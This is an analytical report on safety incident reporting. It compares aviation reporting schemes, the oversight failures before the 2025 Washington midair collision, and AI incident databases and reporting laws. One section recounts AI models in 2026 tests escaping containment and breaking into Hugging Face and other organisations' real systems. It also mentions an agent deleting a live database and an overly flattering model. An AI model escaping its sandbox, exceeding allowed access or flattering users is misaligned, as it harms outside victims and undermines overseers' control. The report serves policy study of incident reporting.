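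Pilots can misremember when surveyed, and those who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the survey a successful proof of concept but said the government would have to fix some of its methods before restarting it. Even so, researchers choose whom to survey, which addresses the main weakness of voluntary reports, that people decide for themselves whether to report.

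### Airline reports and flight recorders

NASA knows little about how a particular airline trains its crews and cannot change that training. Airlines run two programmes of their own that get closer to the cause of a problem.

In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report to a committee that usually includes the airline, the FAA and a labour union. The committee knows enough about the case to arrange extra training for the employee or change a company procedure. Connell counted 254 of these programmes at 110 airlines and other operators in 2016, including 104 for pilots. Most of the programmes that share reports with NASA do so electronically, so the same report can lead to a local fix and add to a national database.

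The arrangement is still spreading. FAA's *Expansion of Aviation Safety Action Program to Support Corporate Safety Management Systems* (January 2026) gave guidance for company-wide versions, which also satisfy a federal requirement for a confidential reporting system. That requirement is part of the formal safety management that the FAA now expects from many operators.

ASAP totals measure risk no better than NASA's do. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a programme for smaller operators, and its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows monthly reports falling from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that safer flying, the end of winter weather and less willingness to report could each explain some of the decline.

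Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data from planes' recorders, so it does not depend on people choosing to file reports. Airlines routinely download the data and look for events such as a steep descent close to the ground. Because the recorders also cover uneventful flights, airlines can calculate how often such events occur. Participation is voluntary, and airlines remove identifying details before sharing the data, according to PRIA (2026), a website that summarises federal rules.

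Recorder data shows how often a problem occurs, and written reports can help explain why. In an invented example, an airline finds from recorder data that 4% of its landings at one airport began with too steep a descent, compared with 1% elsewhere. Pilots might report that controllers there keep planes high to avoid other traffic and then clear them to land late. Without those reports, the airline might retrain its pilots for a problem they had not caused.

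A national programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), pools data from many airlines and the FAA. *Safety Topics* describes a 2025 analysis of planes that line up on a runway and wait there for permission to take off. The longer they waited, the more often undesirable events followed, such as an arriving plane having to abandon its landing. No single crew could have noticed this from its own flights. Finding such a pattern does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and this concern became pressing after the midair collision near Washington in January 2025 that killed 67 people.

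### Europe's mix of duty and choice

Since November 2015, the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff to report listed types of events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They have 72 hours to report, and their employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authorities. Anyone can report other events and hazards voluntarily.

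The duty to report should produce more complete data on the listed events, though people can still fail to notice an event or decide not to report it.

More distinctively, Europe requires organisations to follow up on reports. An organisation that identifies a safety risk in a report must send the authorities any preliminary analysis and planned action within 30 days, and normally its final analysis within three months. Recipients of NASA's alerts have no such duty, and more than half of the alerts in Connell's figures went unanswered.

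The four schemes protect people in different ways:

| Scheme | What it collects | Who receives it first | What it does not protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Voluntary reports from anyone | NASA | Accidents and crimes; the penalty waiver has further exceptions |
| ASAP | Voluntary reports from an operator's staff | The operator's review committee | Crimes, drug or alcohol use, falsification and intentional disregard for safety |
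| FOQA | Recorder data from ordinary flights | The airline | Criminal or deliberate acts |
| Regulation 376/2014 | Mandatory reports of listed events and voluntary reports of others | The employer or a public authority | Wilful misconduct and very serious negligence |

The European rules also protect employees from retaliation by their employer, which matters as much as protection from the state if pilots mainly fear losing their jobs. However, NASA's database is more useful to researchers because anyone can search it, while the EU restricts access to its central collection of reports.

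### Does protection shield negligence?

Critics of these schemes object that a careless pilot can fill in a form and keep flying, that passengers never learn who it was, and that the pilot gives up very little. The FAA acknowledges that some people who have broken a rule may report to look less culpable, but says this has become less common as confidence in the programme has grown.

Defenders of confidential reporting usually point to its exceptions. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper from NASA's programme, says that a voluntary system usually has to exclude crimes and intentional unsafe acts. Those exclusions answer the charge that the system protects deliberate wrongdoing, but most negligence isn't deliberate, so they don't cover it. For example, a pilot who carelessly skips the morning's notices may then enter closed airspace by accident.

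The waiver covers only inadvertent violations, and Rotor & Wing International's *When are Airmens' Actions Inadvertent?* treats this as a real limit. In Ferguson v. NTSB (1982), a federal appeals court ruled against an airline captain who had unintentionally landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming. It held that reckless conduct was not inadvertent and that the waiver did not protect him. The court explained that spilling a cup of coffee while turning round is inadvertent, but spilling it after putting it on the edge of a table is not.

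The restriction on evidence is easier to defend than the waiver. Without the restriction, many pilots would keep quiet and the FAA would have neither the confession nor the safety information, so the rule weakens enforcement very little. The waiver weakens it more, because it spares people whom the FAA caught without their help. It is justified only if it brings in enough reports that would not otherwise exist.

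The waiver clearly isn't the only reason people report. The MD-11 first officer did not think he had exceeded any limits, and wrote that he was reporting to add to the value of the programme. Flight attendants, who have no pilot's certificate to lose, send more than a thousand reports a month. But neither example is much evidence about the pilots the waiver is for, who have just broken a rule and are deciding whether to admit it.

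Europe makes an explicit exception for serious negligence. This answers the critics more directly, but frightened people must judge within 72 hours whether an official might later consider their mistake severe enough to punish. The five-year condition in the American waiver is less fair to someone who makes two honest errors of judgement in a row, but a pilot can at least check it before reporting.

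## Warnings on record before the 2025 Washington air collision

Pilots and controllers reported close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport for decades before an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there on 29 January 2025. The FAA held most of these reports, along with radar data on how often aircraft came close to each other, but it did not move the helicopter route.

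### The collision

At 8:48 p.m., a regional jet flying as American Airlines flight 5342 was about to land when it collided with an Army Black Hawk over the Potomac River, half a mile from the airport. All 64 people on the plane and all three on the helicopter died. The collision was the deadliest American aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

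A controller had asked the jet's crew to switch from the main runway to runway 33, which planes approach from across the river. The helicopter was on Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The NTSB calculated in its final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), that a helicopter at 200 feet over the bank would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach to runway 33, and closer if it flew farther out over the water. The Black Hawk was at about 278 feet, and its altimeters probably read about 100 feet too low.

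The helicopter crew twice told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it, a practice called visual separation. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy (2026) told Congress that the instructor pilot had probably picked out the wrong plane among several sets of lights.

### How often aircraft came close

In March 2025 the NTSB published its first count of close approaches between commercial planes and helicopters near the airport. KBIA (2025) reported 15,214 of them between October 2021 and December 2024, including 85 that were especially close. The final report repeats these figures and adds a third threshold:

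| Distance apart, sideways | Distance apart, vertically | Events | Share of 944,179 arrivals and departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 1.6%, or 1 in 62 |
| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 0.02%, or 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 0.009%, or 1 in 11,100 |

The final report gives 0.004% for the last row, which seems to be an arithmetic error, since 85 ÷ 944,179 is 0.009%. All 85 events involved arriving planes. If half the flights were arrivals, about one in 5,600 landings had such an event, or roughly one every two weeks.

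Many of the 15,214 events were probably not near misses. The count comes from radar, which cannot show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and was deliberately passing it. But without visual separation, controllers would have had to keep a plane and a helicopter at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically. Every event fell short of both minimums, so the count shows how heavily the airport relied on pilots seeing each other, often at night.

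In a second set of radar data, helicopters on Route 4 and the neighbouring Route 1 came within 500 feet of arriving or departing planes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. A separate analysis covers the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened. From January 2024 to January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights there went above the maximum altitude at some point.

The FAA had the raw data for all these counts, but nobody routinely added them up until after the collision, which killed 67 people. Price (2026) says in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, so the NTSB set up a group to document the data and who had used it.

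### Who held the other warnings

People had also filed written reports of close calls in several separate systems:

| Source | Reports near the airport | Who could see them |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports (ASAP) | 85 helicopter close calls, February 2020 to October 2024 | The pilot's airline and the national data-sharing programme, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports (ATSAP) | 26 helicopter close calls, January 2011 to August 2023 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
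| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 helicopter close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reports (ASRS) | 33 helicopter close calls, 1988 to 2024 | Anyone |
| FAA database of near midair collisions | 30 between aircraft of any kind, 1987 to March 2021 | Anyone until 2021, then the FAA's aviation safety office |
| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

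The same event can appear in more than one system, so the rows can't be added together. The NTSB concluded that people reported more than 18 close calls a year in the four years before the accident. Several reports described problems that investigators later found in the collision, including helicopters above their permitted altitude, one controller doing two jobs, and evasive manoeuvres on the approach to runway 33.

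These helicopter reports were easy to miss for anyone reading one report at a time. The 85 from airline pilots were about 0.5% of the 16,116 that pilots filed about the airport in that period, and the 90 mandatory reports were 0.05% of 172,518.

The Army's file was the most misleading of the six, because an officer who checked only the Army's own records would have concluded that the routes were safe. An Army battalion routinely flew the routes, but Army pilots had filed no near-miss reports there. The Army also did not collect flight data that could have revealed whether its helicopters were flying too high, and it took no part in ASIAS.

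Helicopter operators often did not know they had been in a close call, because an airliner's collision-avoidance system can tell its pilots to climb or descend to avoid a helicopter whose crew hears no alarm. One operator changed its procedures after learning that its helicopters had been setting off these alarms in airliners, which is good evidence that sharing the data earlier would have prevented some close calls.

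### The controllers' proposals

In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place as the 2025 accident, controllers in the airport's tower formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. One member recalled hearing that the route had to stay "due to continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB found no record of the proposal or of a reply, so this explanation rests on memory.

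In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The group had chosen them using the FAA's own automated risk reports. The FAA's chart office refused because "hotspots are associated with ground or surface movement", and the chart specification had no equivalent for the air. The office did accept the group's changes to helicopter zone boundaries, which came out of a review of noise complaints.

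Other warnings concerned the volume of traffic. Controllers often sent planes to runway 33 to make room between arrivals on the main runway. In 2023 the facility that guides planes towards the airport asked for a lower arrival rate. Its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political". A contractor who audited the tower also raised concerns about conflicts with the helicopter routes.

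Local helicopter operators and controllers met informally, including at a quarterly event that a police pilot organised. These meetings helped them understand each other's work, but nobody there could change a route, which required a regional FAA director's approval. The director was also supposed to review the helicopter charts every year, but the FAA could not produce a record of any review for Washington.

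### The FAA's explanation

FAA officials admitted at the NTSB's hearing that the air traffic organisation had missed warning signs. The organisation's acting deputy chief operating officer cited the reliance on visual separation as one risk it had overlooked.

The warning signs were less clear before the collision than they look now. One common measure of risk is how often collision-avoidance systems order pilots to manoeuvre. This measure could not detect the danger at the height where it was greatest, because the systems do not give such orders to a descending plane below 900 feet, and the collision happened at under 300. Reagan National therefore looked safer than average, with 13.9 orders per 10,000 flights near the airport between February 2020 and February 2025, against 21.7 nationally.

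The FAA also had an automated tool, ARIA, that scores encounters by how close the aircraft are and how fast they are converging, then sends the riskiest to staff. It produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, a period that includes the collision. Reviewers classed none as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and an FAA manager acknowledged that they might differ on what counted as a possible collision. A very close pass could comply with every rule if a pilot had properly accepted visual separation.

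In 2022 the FAA began a second kind of review to look for patterns across many encounters and tell airports where the risks were. The agency stopped the review after three months to revise the process, and by early 2026 had restarted it only in limited areas.

The airline that operated the jet, the pilots' union and the controllers' union also told investigators that their safety data had not shown a heightened risk of collision. This makes the FAA's failure easier to understand, but the FAA had more data than any of them. The NTSB listed the FAA first in its finding of probable cause, for placing a helicopter route so close to a runway approach and failing to review it regularly.

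### What the NTSB asked for

The NTSB sent the FAA 33 recommendations in February 2026. Those on data, set out by the NTSB (2026), ask the FAA to:

- define a "close proximity encounter" objectively and publish a database of these encounters and their locations
- tell everyone involved in a close call soon enough for them to investigate it
- work with outside organisations on safety data at every air traffic facility, once the transport department's inspector general has audited current practice
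- make sure that the annual reviews of helicopter charts take place

It asked the Army to monitor flight data from its helicopters, find out why pilots were not filing reports, and give flight safety its own staff and budget. One brigade safety manager had been responsible for five battalions and could spend only half his time on flight safety.

### What had changed by December 2026

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after an urgent recommendation from the NTSB, it removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts. It later removed the rest of the route and added "cautionary areas" to the Washington chart, similar to the hotspots it had rejected in 2023. Controllers remembered hearing security reasons for keeping the route, but those reasons evidently did not make it indispensable.

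The FAA also audited helicopter charts nationwide and planned to finish updating them by the end of October 2026. It announced a single agency-wide safety management system to replace the separate systems its branches had run.

In September 2026 the NTSB called 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its safety recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby aircraft, although one of its officials had supported the idea at the hearing. Homendy said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision. They got a less specific warning about 19 seconds before. In November the National Academies warned of continuing safety risks at the airport and called for stronger oversight (Ryan, 2026, *National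 Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*).

Congress took nearly two years to agree on a response. The House and Senate still had competing bills in July 2026 (Ryan's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (2026)). On 7 December, four committees reached a final agreement on the ROTOR Act (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026)). The bill would require ADS-B In by 2031, reform military aviation and order reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026)). AP's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC* (2026) reported that the bill was ready for a vote but not yet law.

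ADS-B In would give pilots a better chance to avoid a collision in the final minute. The route reviews could remove a hazard years earlier, if someone carries them out.

### The missing threshold

Data collection mostly worked in this case, despite the gap in the Army's records, but the response failed. The warnings identified the place and reached an agency that could move the route, some of them as much as 12 years before the collision. They met every part of the test for an actionable signal except the last, because the agency did not change the route.

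Wider access to the data would have helped the Army and the airline most. It would probably have helped the FAA less, because the agency already had nearly all of the data and had heard from its own controllers. FAA rules made the regional director responsible for reviewing the route, but the FAA had set no number of close encounters at which the director had to review it and explain the decision.

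A rule requiring a review of every encounter within one nautical mile laterally and 400 feet vertically would have produced about 13 cases a day, most of them routine. A threshold of 1,500 feet laterally and 200 feet vertically would have produced about two a month. At that average rate, a rule requiring a review of the route after three such encounters in a quarter would have triggered one in the first quarter of the data, more than three years before the collision.

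A review might still have kept Route 4 for security reasons. But the FAA would have had to weigh those reasons in writing against a count of close encounters, instead of letting the proposal disappear. The missing annual reviews also show that an official can ignore a duty if nobody checks, so the decision should go to someone outside the air traffic organisation.

The NTSB's proposed database would supply the definition and the count, and publishing it would let outsiders notice a cluster. The recommendation does not set a level at which the FAA must act.

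## Laws and databases that now collect AI agent failures

The FAA had years of data on close calls near Washington but no threshold at which it had to respond. New laws in Europe and the United States set thresholds at which AI companies must report a failure, but most harm from AI agents falls below them. Public databases accept smaller failures, but most of the ones they record come from news reports.

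### Three collections and a common form

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and accepts submissions from anyone. Submissions are normally links to published accounts, and editors group all accounts of the same event under one incident number. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to find AI incidents in news articles and write the records. MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, started a confidential reporting scheme in 2024 that works more like NASA's for aviation.

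| Collection | Who supplies incidents | What a record contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, usually with a link to a news story | Date, description, alleged developer and deployer, people harmed, linked articles | Anyone |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | Summary, industry, type of harm, people affected, the AI's task | Anyone |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Organisations that had an incident | A de-identified technical account | Organisations that contribute |

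In 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework, which lists 29 items that an AI incident report could include. Seven are mandatory for anyone who uses the format. The framework could make reports from different countries easier to combine, but it does not require anyone to file one.

OECD's automated method got the basics right in the summary of a September 2026 record, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems because of misconfigured test environments. But the record lists the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is a defender's job, although the models were doing attack exercises. A researcher who used that field to find AI systems that had hacked something would miss the case. The record also merges three intrusions by three different models into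 one entry and does not name the models.

Kumar and colleagues list 336 records in which an agent acted, and Wang and colleagues list 253. These lists, which probably overlap, are the better guides to the number of agent failures. MITRE's scheme could in principle capture failures that never reach the news, but only if companies volunteer them.

### Who must report, and when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. In the United States, California and New York have the best-known state laws.

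| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Original start 2 August 2026; depends on a proposed delay to the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
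| EU code of practice | As Article 55, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office | Voluntary, for companies that signed |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | In force since January 2026 |
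| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, in most cases until December 2027. The proposal would keep Article 73's start date but delay the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Until those rules take effect, Article 73 will apply to very little.

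Both articles use the same definition of a serious incident. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The firm adds that many of these terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticised.

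The reporting period under Article 73 starts when a provider knows of the incident and has established that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later, much as carmakers can update their crash reports to NHTSA. The penalties are heavier than NHTSA's. According to Latham & Watkins, a company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

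The code of practice also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three places where the code calls for companies to consider near misses, such as when they reassess whether their safety measures are adequate. But companies keep this information to themselves. A developer can change its own tests after a near miss, but its competitors may not hear about it, just as TWA did not hear about United's warning in 1974.

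Wei and Heim found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, so the US had no federal requirement. States have since passed their own laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those of California, New York and Illinois, all of which include incident reporting. MITRE's scheme is one option for American companies that want to report voluntarily.

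California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about. The California Assembly describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
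- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been hurt. *SB 53* also lets members of the public file reports, which could reveal incidents that a company has missed or kept quiet about. However, nobody outside government can read the reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute.

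Large developers must also send California periodic summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for submitting them. The summaries cover the period before release, when the public knows least about a model, but they assess what might happen rather than record actual incidents.

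### Ordinary failures that nobody has to report

Probably none of these laws would cover an agent that deletes a customer's live database, as in the Replit case. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system, so Article 73 would not apply. The company whose model powers the agent might have to report the incident under Article 55, but only if the harm was serious, and it may never learn of the deletion. California's law would apply only if the incident involved deaths, injuries, enormous damage or a particular kind of deception.

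The examples below are hypothetical. The EU column assumes that the agent runs on a model with systemic risk, and that the model's provider has signed the code and knows what happened.

| Failure | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database, and the customer restores it from a backup | Probably not | No |
| An agent deletes the only copy of a company's records | Possibly, as serious harm to property | No |
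| An agent spends $3,000 without permission | No | No |
| An agent sends a confidential contract to the wrong person | Probably not, unless the leak breaches rights such as data protection | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably not, if nobody is hurt |
| An agent slips out of its developer's control and shuts down hospital equipment, and a patient dies | Yes | Yes |

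The first two rows differ because, under the Commission's draft guidance as Taylor Wessing summarises it, whether harm to property is serious depends partly on whether the damage is permanent. A good backup can therefore make an incident unreportable, even though the same mistake by the agent could do permanent damage to a customer without one.

The federal order on car crashes can require a report when a crash involving an automated driving system causes about $1,000 of property damage. California's threshold for purely financial harm from AI is $1 billion, so a flaw in an agent that caused 300,000 unauthorised purchases of $3,000 each, or $900 million in total, would fall below it.

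No regulator receives reports of the deletions and leaks near the top of the table, although a safety engineer looking for a common fault in coding agents would find the evidence in them. Gailmard and colleagues' warning about overwhelmed agencies does suggest there are good reasons not to collect every small failure.

### Agents that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI (2026) said they had been trying to get the test's solutions. The company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

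Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into three organisations' real systems. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

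The review supplied something that public data on AI agents usually lack, a measure of exposure:

141,006 runs ÷ 6 runs with a break-in ≈ 1 in 23,500

That rate applies only to hacking tests in which the model could have reached the internet, so it doesn't indicate how often agents do this in ordinary use.

Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models were told they had no internet access when they did, so they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. That reasonably describes how the incidents began, but it fits some of the later behaviour less well. In all four runs of the most serious case, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. A newer model in a different test stopped once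 it realised this. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference, since the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

### How the events became known

None of these events first reached the public through a mandated report:

| Event | Who noticed | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
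| Break-ins at three organisations, from April | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July | Anthropic's statement of 30 July |
| Activity by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a software registry, in May | Independent security researchers | The researchers' own account in September |

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. The company wrote in its announcement, which KQED quotes, that the attack "matches the 'agentic attacker' scenario" that the industry had been expecting. Without OpenAI's statement five days later, the databases might have recorded the case as an attack by an unknown criminal.

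In Anthropic's case, neither of the two victim organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had detected anything. Probably nobody would have known if Anthropic had not searched its old records. Axios reports that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing. These disclosures came close together because companies had started looking, so they are weak evidence of whether such events became more common that summer.

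OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. According to Axios's summary of the company's 26 August technical report, an internal team saw agents go online without permission about a month before 27 June. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

As staff understood them at the time, these were near misses, which the laws do not require companies to report, except under California's deception category. So even if every company had complied, a regulator would most likely have heard nothing until after the break-in. The people who could have stopped the test already had the information, much as FAA officials did before the Washington collision.

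### What OpenAI told the EU, and what it left out

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company did not file a report on RubyGems, which a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

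Hennis instead says that the report the Commission confirmed in early September was about the German website. Euractiv is more likely to be right, because it spoke to the Commission and describes each incident separately. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also says that OpenAI informed the AI Office about the events at Hugging Face.

Hennis's legal analysis supports OpenAI's position on the website incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and agents filling a dormant website with chatter falls far short of serious harm to property. The RubyGems incident is harder to judge because the facts are in dispute. The security researchers say the agents tried to exploit a vulnerability, while OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

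This dispute is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold. If companies had been required to report whenever an agent used an outside system without authorisation, the AI Office could have examined the logs and decided for itself how serious the RubyGems activity was. Under the present rule, the company makes that judgement first, and outsiders find out only if someone else notices. The code of practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is meant to make companies less reluctant to report, but they still decide how serious an incident is.

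Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI filed its report on Hugging Face on time. Hennis reports that the Commission declined to say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot compare dates, which is how late crash reports like Tesla's are found.

In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such behaviour faster, and disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions.

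### The Commission's questions

The AI Office has been sending developers formal requests for information. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) reports that Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed a first round in late August. Later reports date the requests about the break-ins to October. There may have been two rounds, a general one and then a more specific one for OpenAI and Anthropic.

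In October, Virkkunen listed three topics: security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of; evaluation by outsiders; and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission also wanted more detail on the break-ins and on whether any victims were in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

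On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

The main legal obstacle is an exemption for research. Huxiu explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and that a company becomes a "provider" by putting a model on the market. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three victims all happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way.

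The wording of Europe's rules supports lawyers who doubt that they apply, at least for OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI said it never planned to release that model, which its investigation identified as the main driver of the attack. Constantin (2026) also wrote in August, in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that the rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed.

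People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The argument looks strongest when one of the models involved was also on the market, because its provider clearly has duties under the Act. Herbosch thinks the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The duty to report would have been much more doubtful if only an unreleased prototype had attacked Hugging Face, even though the damage could have been the same.

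Developers need to find out what a model can do before they release it, and a heavy reporting burden might lead them to test less. That is a good reason to exempt building and testing a model, but the exemption need not extend to break-ins at other companies. Both developers ran these tests without safeguards they use on their public products, so a containment failure was more dangerous than it would have been during an ordinary customer's use.

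California's disengagement rules had the opposite gap, covering tests but not commercial robotaxi services. In both cases, whether a company must report depends on the stage of development, even though the people affected face the same harm.

### Action by public authorities

The Hugging Face report comes closest to being a mandated AI incident report that led an authority to act. After the AI Office received the report, the Commission said it was examining it and then sent formal questions. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had both made the attack public in July, and the questions also went to Anthropic and other developers, so the Commission might well have asked them based on the news alone. It has not announced an order or a fine based on the report.

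According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the California office that receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. LawAI, a legal research institute, said it was "far from clear" whether the three state laws required a report. Nobody died or was injured, so the answer in California probably depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI in the way SB 53 describes.

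Public disclosure still had consequences in the United States. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, California's governor ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

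Authorities may have acted on other reports in private, since neither California nor the AI Office publishes what it receives. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed. If companies have filed few or no reports, the summary will not show whether their agents caused little harm or the harm fell below the reporting threshold.

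## What a useful AI agent incident report would contain

Lower reporting thresholds would give regulators more reports of AI agent failures, but a report helps prevent the next failure only if it shows what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues adopt the idea, used in aviation and other fields, that an accident has a chain of causes. They sort these causes into three kinds.

### Three kinds of cause

System factors are features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include its training data, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools. In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

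Contextual factors come from the particular task and its surroundings. For example, a customer-service agent might normally look up a customer's past orders before giving advice. If the order system limits how many requests it accepts, some customers will get generic advice instead, even though the agent has not changed.

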